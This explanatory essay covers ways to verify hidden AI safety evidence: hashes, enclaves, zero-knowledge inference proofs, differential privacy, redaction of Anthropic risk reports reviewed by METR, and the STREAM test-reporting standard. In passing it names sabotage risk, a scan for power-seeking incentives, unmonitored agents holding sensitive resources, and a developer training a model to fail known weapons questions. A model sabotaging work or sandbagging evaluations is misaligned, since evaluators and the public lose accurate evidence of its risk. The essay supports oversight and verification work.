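A developer that withholds part of a document can sometimes still prove a claim about the missing part. Several technical methods let outsiders check a claim about hidden data, or get an answer from the data without seeing the records. These methods can considerably reduce a conflict between transparency and secrecy, but each still requires trusting someone and proves something narrower than it may first appear to.

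### Committing to a document before revealing it

The cheapest method is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the content of a document without showing it. It uses a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and for a modern function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer would proceed like this:

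1. It finishes the document and attaches a long random number.
2. It computes the hash of the two together and publishes it with a date, somewhere it cannot alter the entry later.
3. Months or years afterwards, it gives the document and the random number to a court, a regulator or the public.
4. The recipient computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

The random number prevents guessing. Suppose the developer in the toxin test commits only to how many of the thirty volunteers who used the model planned the step correctly. There are 31 possible answers, so without the random number anyone could hash all of them and see which one matched the commitment.

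If a document's hash matches one the developer published earlier, that proves the developer had exactly this text when it published the hash. This would be useful under California's SB 53, which gives outsiders no way to confirm that the unredacted copy a developer keeps is the original. A developer could publish the hash of the full text beside the redacted version at almost no cost. It could also hash each paragraph separately and combine the hashes into one. It could then show a judge a single disputed paragraph and prove that the paragraph was in the original.

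A commitment does not show that the record is complete. A developer could run the toxin test five times, commit to all five results and later reveal only the most flattering. Publishing a numbered list of planned tests in advance makes this harder, because a gap in the numbers would be visible, but it does not expose tests that were never listed. The text may also have been false when the developer committed to it. And a commitment does not force the developer to reveal the document, so it needs a legal duty or an independent custodian behind it.

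### Sending the question to the data

A remote query system lets a researcher analyse data that stay with their holder. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, developed one called PySyft. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how it works. The holder keeps the real data on its own server, alongside a mock version with the same structure and invented contents. A researcher studies the mock version, writes an analysis and submits the code, with rules on what the code may read and who may receive the output. The holder reviews the code and, if it approves, runs it on the real data. The researcher then receives the result without seeing the records.

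This protects the holder better than it protects the researcher. A company can refuse an awkward question, or remove the worst cases from the data before running the code, and the researcher may not be able to tell. A published log of refused queries would reveal the refusals, and an earlier commitment to the dataset would reveal later removals, but not what the company left out at the start.

One weakness of code review is that harmless results can combine into a harmful one. A researcher might ask how many users in a small town discussed an eating disorder with a chatbot, then ask the same about everyone in the town except one woman. Each answer is only a number, but subtracting the second from the first shows whether she discussed it.

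### Adding noise to protect individuals

Differential privacy adds random noise to each answer so that subtracting one answer from another doesn't reliably reveal a person's data. If two datasets are identical except that one omits a single person's records, any answer must be at most e^ε times as likely with either dataset as with the other. The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection.

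At ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65. Someone who was 50% sure the woman was in the data could be at most 62% sure after seeing the answer. At ε = 1, the limit is 73%. These limits hold no matter what else that person knows about her, which older methods of de-identification could not guarantee.

For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the largest change one person can make to the count, divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale. If each user counts once and ε is 0.5, the scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8.

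Now suppose the company wants to publish ten such counts, and the same user might appear in all of them. Each release gives away a little more, so the budgets add up. If the ten share a total ε of 1, each gets 0.1. The scale rises to 10 and the standard deviation to about 14. Say that 120 users asked for help with phishing emails and 6 asked how to grow a dangerous pathogen:

| | One count at ε = 0.5 | One of ten counts sharing ε = 1 |
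|---|---|---|
| Noise scale | 2 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 2.8 | About 14 |
| Range containing 95% of published results, true count 120 | 114 to 126 | 90 to 150 |
| Range containing 95% of published results, true count 6 | 0 to 12 | −24 to 36 |
| Chance that a true count of 6 comes out at zero or below | 2.5% | 27% |

The count of 120 is nearly as good as the exact figure in the first case and still usable in the second. The count of 6 is unreliable in the first case and useless in the second, where more than a quarter of releases would wrongly indicate that nobody asked. This hardly matters in a report on popular uses of a chatbot, but it matters a great deal for safety because the rarest requests may be the most dangerous. A company should not present a noisy figure for such a group as reassurance. It can give the exact count to a regulator in confidence, though that again raises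 the question of whom to trust.

The amount of noise needed depends on how the counts are designed. If each user falls into only one of the ten categories, every count can use the full privacy budget, an ε of 1, with a noise scale of only 1. If a company counts conversations and one user may have had 40 of them, it must multiply the noise by 40 or cap how many it counts per person.

Differential privacy also doesn't prove that the company is honest. The reader can't check the original count, before noise was added, and the noise makes it somewhat harder to detect a false number from a dishonest company.

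### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

The problem is harder when both sides have something to protect. A developer doesn't want to give its weights to a tester, and the tester doesn't want to give its questions to a developer that might train on them. Until recently, one side had to risk sharing, usually with only a contract to protect it.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The two sides first agree on the code for the test. The chip then uses a key built into its hardware to sign an attestation, a statement of exactly what software the enclave has loaded. Each side checks the attestation against the code it approved, then encrypts its material and sends it. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

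OpenMined tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. Trask and colleagues report that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The slow part was people approving code, which would presumably take longer with a real model and a few thousand dangerous questions. The outside researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would rarely allow for its own model.

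By August 2026, Google was willing to try this approach with a commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and describes two tests. The auditing organisation AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that maintains benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. Google did not see the model's responses either.

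The pilot is good evidence that two organisations with real secrets can run a test this way, though it used a small model that was no longer Google's newest. Google supplied the cloud as well as the model, so the testers' secrecy depended on the attestation being sound. According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, the user of an enclave must trust the chipmaker's keys and its internal software, and must also trust that nobody can infer secrets from side channels such as the timing of operations. Researchers have found side-channel flaws in earlier enclaves, and Trask and colleagues warn that large clusters of chips may leak more through the way the chips communicate.

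Song cites measurements on an H100 in which the protection reduced output modestly, by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. The funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10,943,400 over two years to build the system, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. NIST has also begun working with OpenMined to run evaluations with PySyft, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

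Double-blind testing has drawbacks for safety work. A developer that cannot see the questions or the answers can't dispute a bad score, and it can't fix a dangerous weakness until the tester decides to describe it. The tester, meanwhile, does not know whether customers get the same model it tested in the enclave.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof can help with that last problem. It convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it needs no special chip. For example, it could show that a particular reply came from a particular model while keeping the model's weights secret.

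Anthropic released an open-source prototype for this, FlashProve, on November 2, 2026. It had developed the system with researchers from EPFL, MIT and several companies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a user today cannot tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model, or whether an attacker has altered the reply on its way. In outline, a proof of this kind works as follows:

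1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It runs the model on a user's prompt and returns the reply.
3. It restates the computation as an enormous set of equations, which all hold only if every step followed from the prompt and the committed weights.
4. A hash of the provider's own working picks the random points at which to check the equations, so the provider cannot choose convenient ones. A false step upsets the equations almost everywhere, and a modest number of checks will catch it.
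5. The provider masks the values at those points with random numbers. The finished proof then gives away nothing about the weights, and the user can check it on an ordinary computer.

Without masking, each proof exposes a little of the model. *Sable* (2026) presents another proof system, which has no masking and would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. It therefore suits open-weight models, whose weights are already public. Its proofs are also large, at 134.8 MiB for a sequence of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

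The main practical objection to such proofs is that they are slow. According to Song, zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 chip for a proof about a model with 13 billion parameters. Song considers FlashProve the most efficient system so far. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it reaches 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song adds that the baseline is the time a well-tuned system takes to read text, which is already a very efficient stage.

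Few companies would pay 70 times as much for computing to prove every reply they send. Proving a safety test is more practical because it involves far fewer replies. At FlashProve's reported speed, one H100 could prove a test of a thousand questions, with a thousand tokens each, in about two and a half hours. A provider could also prove a random 1% of its replies, chosen after it had sent them, although that would nearly double its computing costs.

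A more awkward problem is that FlashProve proves a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Song explains that it uses whole-number arithmetic on compressed weights, while commercial systems use rounded decimals and many shortcuts. On a long reply their outputs can diverge, and an honest provider would then be unable to produce a proof. The failure could also leak information, because it depends on values inside the model.

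Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, checks random samples of the actual computation and allows for rounding, but at the default settings a provider could cheat on just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as routing a request to a cheaper model, would corrupt far more than half. Detecting cheating on as little as a tenth of the computation would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even with only 153 samples, proving a reply from a very small model took about 570 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds to generate it.

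Both systems prove where a reply came from, but not that the model is as capable or safe as the customer expects. Song describes an attack, Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a model that looks huge but contains weights that do almost nothing. Every proof is valid because the replies do come from the committed weights, but the customer doesn't get the large model they paid for. A dangerous model can also produce valid proofs. If an evaluator tested the committed weights beforehand, the customer can use the proofs to confirm that they are using the tested model, but whether the evaluator asked the right questions remains a matter of judgement.

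Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, a more ambitious use that has the same gap. A developer could prove what some of its chips computed, but an inspector would also have to know that the developer had no other chips.

### Tang's proposal for replayable safety tests

Developers usually publish the results of their safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. In Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, objects that outsiders cannot confirm that the tested model is the one they are using, or that the record of the test is complete. "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow may be different models. Software makers have a partial answer to the equivalent problem, because they can publish a hash for each component of a program. Tang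 would apply the idea to AI in three steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash of each version it deploys as part of the model's name, and runs the model in a mode that always gives the same output for the same input.
2. It carries out the tests for the system card inside a secure enclave, which records the full transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. It places a copy of the deployed system in escrow, meaning with a custodian, and commits in advance to a date or condition for its release. The condition might be that public models have already overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone can then repeat the tests and compare the results.

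Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

Delaying release is useful because weights that are dangerous to publish in 2026 may be harmless once better models are freely available. A developer that knows outsiders will eventually rerun its tests also has a reason to report them accurately now. But someone has to decide when public models have overtaken the old one, and a developer may resist that finding for commercial reasons. The escrowed copy is also one more copy that could be stolen. And an enclave can record one test in full without revealing that the developer ran six others and discarded them, so the developer would have to register its tests before running them. The proposal could considerably reduce the trade-offs between openness, privacy and security that Tang hopes to eliminate, but the public would still depend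 on the custodian and the chipmaker during the years before release.

Tang's immediate example was the recommendation engine behind the "For You" feed on the social network X, which SpaceXAI had asked for help in releasing. Tang writes that publishing the weights alone could have created risks of fraud and would not have established which system X had released. *Demoted, but not labelled*, a blogger's examination of the code, quotes X's announcement of August 13, 2026, which promised to release the code that affects a post's visibility. But X left out the instructions it gives to a language model that looks for coordinated spam, to make the system harder to game. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports researchers' complaint that the code published in an earlier release that year did not help anyone trying to understand how X works.

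The spam instructions are a fair candidate for the methods above, because spammers could use the instructions to avoid detection and wrongly demoted users have good reason to want them examined. X could publish a hash of the instructions so that it could not change them unnoticed after a complaint. It could also let an auditor run a set of real replies through the detector inside an enclave and publish how often the detector mislabelled them. Someone outside X would have to choose the replies, because the attestation would be equally valid if X picked easy examples.

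## Redacting a published safety policy or risk report

Developers publish most safety documents without using cryptography. They write a document, remove what they consider sensitive and post the rest. California's SB 53 lists the grounds for removing text and requires developers to describe what they removed, but it doesn't explain how to redact a document without making it misleading. Anthropic's risk reports show the redaction process in unusual detail because the evaluator METR has reviewed them since October 2025 with access to private material.

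### The procedure

1. Write the complete version first, for colleagues only. Authors who write for the public from the start leave things out as they go, and nobody can review an omission that never reached the page.
2. Mark every sensitive passage and give each one a single ground, which is easier to test than several. If a passage seems to need two grounds, it probably contains two pieces of information, and the author should split it.
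3. Look for a less specific wording before deleting anything. A range or a comparison often tells readers what they need to know and is of little use to an attacker or a competitor.
4. Read the public version by itself and check each conclusion against the evidence still on the page. If too little evidence remains, the developer can restore some of it, soften the conclusion or tell readers that the conclusion depends on something they cannot see.
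5. Ask an outsider to read both versions. The authors remember what they removed and will fill the gaps without noticing.
6. Publish a redaction note with the document. It should let a reader find each gap, understand the ground for it and know whether it affects the conclusions.
7. Keep the original unaltered, so that a court or regulator can compare it with the public text, and publish its hash on the day of release.

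Choosing the ground and the new wording takes the most judgement. In the invented toxin test, the developer might decide as follows:

| Passage in the complete version | Ground | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| The phrasing that gets past the filter | Public safety | "Testers found a phrasing that defeated the filter. We have repaired it." |
| The volunteers' names | Privacy | "Sixty volunteers without laboratory training" |
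| The computing power used to train the filter | Trade secret | Nothing, because no conclusion depends on it |
| The size of the effect and its margin of error | None | The same text, uncut |

The margin of error is no use to an attacker, but it is easy to lose when somebody shortens a paragraph.

### Choosing an accurate ground

Anthropic published the first report in the series, a pilot, in October 2025. In it, the company argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave two grounds for removing text: the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or the public would gain too little from it to justify the loss of commercial secrecy. The second ground is stricter than California's because it weighs the company's interest against the public's.

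According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far some internal research had progressed. METR agreed that all of this fell under the two grounds for redaction and thought the details would plausibly help competitors.

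The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, explained each redaction in a footnote. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers a version from March 2026, counts five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR thought all five were defensible but two of the labels were inexact. One of the passages labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR thought the passage redacted for public safety also concerned operational security, which usually means keeping adversaries from learning how an organisation protects itself.

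These errors are small, but the choice of label matters. "Intellectual property" is a broad term that includes patents, which are public documents. SB 53 recognises trade secrets, so a developer that redacts a framework under that law has to show that the passage meets the legal definition of a trade secret, and calling it "commercially sensitive" may not be enough. The double label METR suggested for the safety passage is more accurate than the original, but splitting the passage would be better because readers could then judge each reason separately.

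The more serious mistake is to label commercial material as security-sensitive. METR did not find this in either report, but the temptation is obvious, since outsiders hesitate to challenge a security claim in case they are wrong. One way to test a label is to ask whether the developer would show the passage to a rival company's security team if the team promised to use it only for defence. A developer whose real worry is attackers should have little objection, so if it would still refuse, its reason for redacting is probably commercial.

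Five footnotes from one company are weak evidence about the industry, especially because Anthropic had invited a reviewer. Anyone can also count the redactions in a framework posted under SB 53, but not the omissions in a summary published under the EU code, because the code doesn't require summaries to mark them.

### What an outside reader can settle

For both sabotage reports, METR judged the redactions on four criteria:

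- scope, meaning what kind of material Anthropic removed and how much;
- justification, meaning whether the stated reasons fit the passages;
- balance, meaning whether the company's legitimate interest outweighs the public's interest in knowing;
- materiality, meaning whether anything removed bears on METR's disagreements with the report.

Materiality is the most useful of these to the public, because outsiders cannot assess it without seeing the missing text. In the pilot, METR found that only two related groups of redactions mattered. They concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked the company to summarise what it was withholding. Readers of the final report learned that METR had received some details about Opus 4.1 and an estimate of the growth in "effective compute",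 a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, but the details and the estimate stayed private.

This is a good result for step three. METR's agreement that the low risk extended to Opus 4.1 depended on redacted information, so readers have to trust METR on this. But they know which conclusion is affected and what sort of evidence supports it. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which gives some assurance that nobody quietly altered the text elsewhere.

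METR's review improved the report as well as the redactions. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic also showed the full text to its own Stress-Testing Team and asked for the team's opinion on the redactions. Employees can catch a poor reason for a redaction, but they are less free than outsiders to complain about it publicly.

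Comparing the redacted and complete versions of a report cannot reveal information that appears in neither. During the Opus 4.6 review, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and METR says it did not assess whether the answers belonged in the report. In one answer, Anthropic said that an automated scan for incentives that might teach a model to seek power had failed to run on 4% of its training environments. A basic human check suggested that those environments were no worse than the rest. METR published the figure and said it added some uncertainty. Other information Anthropic shared about its scans and human review led METR to downgrade a related concern from significant to minor. Outside readers should therefore ask what the developer knows but left out of the complete version, as well as what it redacted.

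The developer may also have power over the review itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of the August 2026 report, discloses that Anthropic could redact any of the review's text or veto it altogether. Anthropic did neither, and the changes METR made after Anthropic's comments did not alter the conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto is still a bad term to accept because the public may never hear of the reviews that a developer blocks. A right to redact does less damage if the reviewer can always tell readers that the developer used it, and METR obtained the right to disclose redactions in its later work.

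### A weak argument with no redactions

A public report can fail to support its conclusion for reasons other than redaction. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Much of it came from a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

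METR would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR's updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the February report as having no specific redactions, so restoring deleted text could not have fixed this problem. A developer should therefore check whether its conclusions hold in both the complete and public versions. If a conclusion fails only in the public version, the redactions are the cause. If it fails in both, the developer needs better evidence or a weaker claim.

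METR published the updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report, but it recommended that people read the original. This was sensible, because if a reviewer replaces its criticism whenever the developer corrects a document, readers lose the record of what the developer first considered good enough.

### The factor of 2 in the August 2026 report

In its August 2026 public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relayed this to investors, saying that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

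The number matters because Anthropic's policy uses it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic reaches it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided AI is a plausible cause. (Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.) A reader who knew the policy would have taken the August statement to mean Anthropic was still below the threshold.

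The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

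In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15. METR also considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In Anthropic's defence, 1.97 is less than 2 and the company privately leaned towards a lower figure, so the public sentence fairly reported its best guess. But a difference of 0.03 is meaningless for a quantity this hard to measure. METR's later assessment of a related measure gave an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" may well imagine 1.3 or 1.6, and has no reason to suspect that Anthropic thought the figure might already be above 2.

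The redaction and the wording did different kinds of damage. If Anthropic had published its estimate and kept the sentence as it was, readers would have seen a number just under 2 and could have discounted the sentence themselves. If it had instead kept every figure secret but written that the speed-up was "close to a factor of 2 and possibly above it", readers would still have been unable to check the estimate, but they would have known the most important thing about it. A competitor would have learned hardly anything more than the published sentence revealed.

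The redaction prevented outsiders from checking the claim, but the misleading impression came mostly from the wording. Protecting trade secrets does not justify that wording, because the missing caveat would not have shown anyone how to speed up research. A developer that removes the evidence for a conclusion should keep the caveats, since they are then the only sign of how uncertain the conclusion is.

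The correction was also slow. METR published its review on November 5, nearly twelve weeks after Benzinga's article. By then, according to Cotra, Anthropic had stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for this one. A reader of both versions could have published a review on the same day as the report, which would have caught the problem before anyone relied on the sentence.

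None of this suggests that Anthropic used redaction to hide embarrassing information. The same commentator was pleasantly surprised by how much the August report admitted, including that unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources in one case and that Anthropic had an internal model somewhat more capable than its best public one. This openness makes the case harder to condemn than outright concealment, but redaction still removed a caveat about the company's own threshold.

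### Anthropic's reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic's answer is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions.

The commercial reason for redaction soon strained that approach. When METR assessed from inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

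In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a House of Commons committee, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, calls the redacted material "highly commercially sensitive" and useful to other developers. This could express a worry that rivals will take Anthropic's customers, or a worry that faster progress everywhere is dangerous, which is a public safety argument. If safety is the main reason for the redaction, the company should explain how a rival's progress would endanger the public. Otherwise, it should label the redaction commercial and defend it on those grounds.

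White also concedes that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had already said much the same on X.

On December 4, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for the unredacted assessment in confidence by December 11. He did not dispute the commercial interest, but argued that a reason against publication does not rule out confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee. The logic is sound. Anthropic could still object that a committee might leak, but that separate claim needs its own support. A developer that records a reason for each redaction should also record which readers that reason applies to.

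Treating help to other developers as a harm raises another difficulty. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because law and custom make it hard for competitors to share details privately. She adds that published reports already contain too little detail for another company to copy a safeguard and find out whether it works. She also wants outside scientists to be able to read the evidence, disagree with the evaluator, and tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that intellectual property will prevent complete openness.

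Her argument is strong for methods of monitoring a model or catching sabotage, where everyone benefits if rivals improve, but much weaker for methods that make training more efficient. A developer could apply this distinction when redacting the complete version, and publish a safeguard in detail even if the neighbouring paragraph on training must be removed. The distinction will be hard to apply to some passages, since the way a company filters its training data may affect both safety and performance.

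### Writing a note that readers can check

A redaction note is useless if it says only that the developer removed some information for security and commercial reasons, which would be true of almost any document. Readers cannot tell from it where the gaps are, which reason applies to each, or whether the missing text would undermine the conclusions.

Even one sentence about redactions can help readers judge a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text says so. The sentence doesn't give the number of redactions or the reasons for them, but it tells readers whether the missing information matters to the conclusions, and it comes from an organization that had seen the evidence.

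A note on extensive redactions has to explain more. For the assessment inside Anthropic, METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the best evidence, quoted the reason, and listed in a table which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. In such cases, the reviewer can still name the conclusion that depends on the hidden material and say how confident it would be in that conclusion without the material. METR did something similar in its review of the February risk report by saying what it would have concluded from the report alone.

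For the toxin test, an adequate note might read:

> We removed one sentence from the safeguards section on public safety grounds because it gave a phrasing that defeated our filter, which we have since repaired. We removed one figure, the computing power used to train the filter, from the training section as a trade secret. Neither redaction affects our finding that the model helped untrained volunteers. An outside evaluator has read both versions and agrees with this note, except that it would have published the computing figure.

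The evaluator's dissent costs the developer little, and it shows readers that the evaluator was free to disagree.

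## Publishing test details and discoveries that could help an attacker

In the toxin test, the developer could cut one sentence and leave the finding intact. Most dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could seriously help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, are harder to report because the questions are much of the evidence. Without them, readers have to take the score on trust. Similarly, when a model finds a flaw in a program or a cipher, the proof that the flaw exists may also work as an attack.

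### What a reader needs in order to check a result

Suppose that 6 of 30 volunteers planned the toxin step correctly without the model, compared with 18 of 30 who used it. The success rate rises by 40 percentage points, from 20% to 60%. With groups this small, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 17 to 63 points, so the model almost certainly helped, but the effect could have been modest or very large. A developer can publish all these numbers without hinting at which toxin it tested.

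Other details carry more danger, though usually only in their most specific form:

| Detail | What a reader can judge from it | Danger in publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the test resembles the real threat | High for the exact questions, low for the type of task |
| Sample | Whether luck or selective choice explains the score | None |
| Baseline | Whether the model adds anything to a search engine or an expert | Low, if the developer leaves out people's names |
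| Scoring | Whether a high mark means real competence | High for the answer key, low for the marking method |
| Prompting | Whether the testers tried hard enough | High for prompts that defeat safeguards, low for the number of attempts and the tools allowed |
| Uncertainty | How far the score might move in a repeat | None |

Prompting is the easiest of these to neglect. A capable model can score badly because it refused the questions or because the testers gave up early. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that reporting results only with safeguards on makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed them. A developer can address this without publishing the prompts, for example by stating in one sentence that testers used a version trained not to refuse, gave it web search and kept the best of ten attempts.

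### Harmful skills, spoiled tests and classified material

Some test material teaches a harmful skill. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on completing a critical part of an attack, or on a specific pathogen when the facts aren't widely known. As with the toxin answers, delaying publication doesn't solve the problem. The developer can instead show the questions to a specialist body and tell the public what type of task they set. It should also check that the knowledge is scarce, because a weapons test can include facts from undergraduate textbooks that aren't dangerous to publish.

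Other questions are harmless to read but lose their value once they are public. Models learn from text gathered on the web, so a later model may be trained on a published question and its answer, and can then reproduce the answer without having the skill being tested. Test designers therefore keep some questions, called a held-out set, private while the test is in use. Suppose a designer publishes 20 of 120 questions, chosen at random, and a later model gets 90% of those right but only 60% of the private ones. That gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the designer should ignore the public score.

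The leak can distort the result in either direction, depending on the test. A model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous on a test of weapons knowledge and safer on a test of whether it refuses. A developer that knew the exact weapons questions could also train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying skill in place. This reason for secrecy ends once a question is retired, because the designer can then publish it and let critics see what earlier models were asked. A developer that cites this reason should be able to say when the questions will be retired.

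A developer can't choose to publish test details that are classified. A company can't classify its own notes, so if it says that test material is classified, readers can ask which agency classified it. Nuclear weapons are a special case in the US, where the Atomic Energy Act restricts weapons design information from the moment anyone produces it, including a private company. The most the public can expect is a statement that the agency tested the model and reached a certain conclusion. Few outside experts hold the necessary clearance, and those who disagree with the agency may be unable to explain why.

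### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. For trials with volunteers, like the toxin test, it offers only preliminary guidance. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

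- Threat relevance: which attacker and which ability the test concerns, what score would show that the model has or lacks that ability, and a sample question with an answer.
- Construction and scoring: the number and format of the questions, how the designers wrote and checked the marking criteria, and how well graders agree.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards in force and how the testers drew out the model's best performance.
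- Performance: average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other conditions.
- Baseline: who the human comparison group were and how they did, or why no such comparison was feasible.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, a forecast for future models, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

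Some criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet all 28. For example, 23 apply to a machine-graded test with a human baseline. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion, based only on information in the report itself.

The threshold criterion is probably the most valuable because it limits what a developer can argue after seeing the score. In one of STREAM's example answers, the developer registers in advance with an outside body that a score under 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. If a model then got 28 of 48 questions right, or 58%, the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 72% because the test is so short, and a repeat with similar questions could easily produce a score above 60%. A reader who knew only that the model scored below the threshold would miss this uncertainty.

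STREAM gives developers two ways to handle sensitive details. A developer may black out most of a sample question if what remains shows how hard the task is. The example provided hides the pathogen and the genetic change, but states that four missing steps run to about 600 words and that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. A developer may also omit a sensitive detail without losing marks if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement about it in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many test details with such institutes, so they may lack only the public statement.

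These statements are more useful when an institute has checked that the answers are right than when it confirms only that it received the answer key, which tells readers very little. McCaslin and colleagues also make the same allowance for proprietary methods as for security risks, so a developer could earn full marks while withholding its prompting techniques for commercial reasons. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer that ran a useless test and described it candidly would score well, although readers could at least see that the test was useless.

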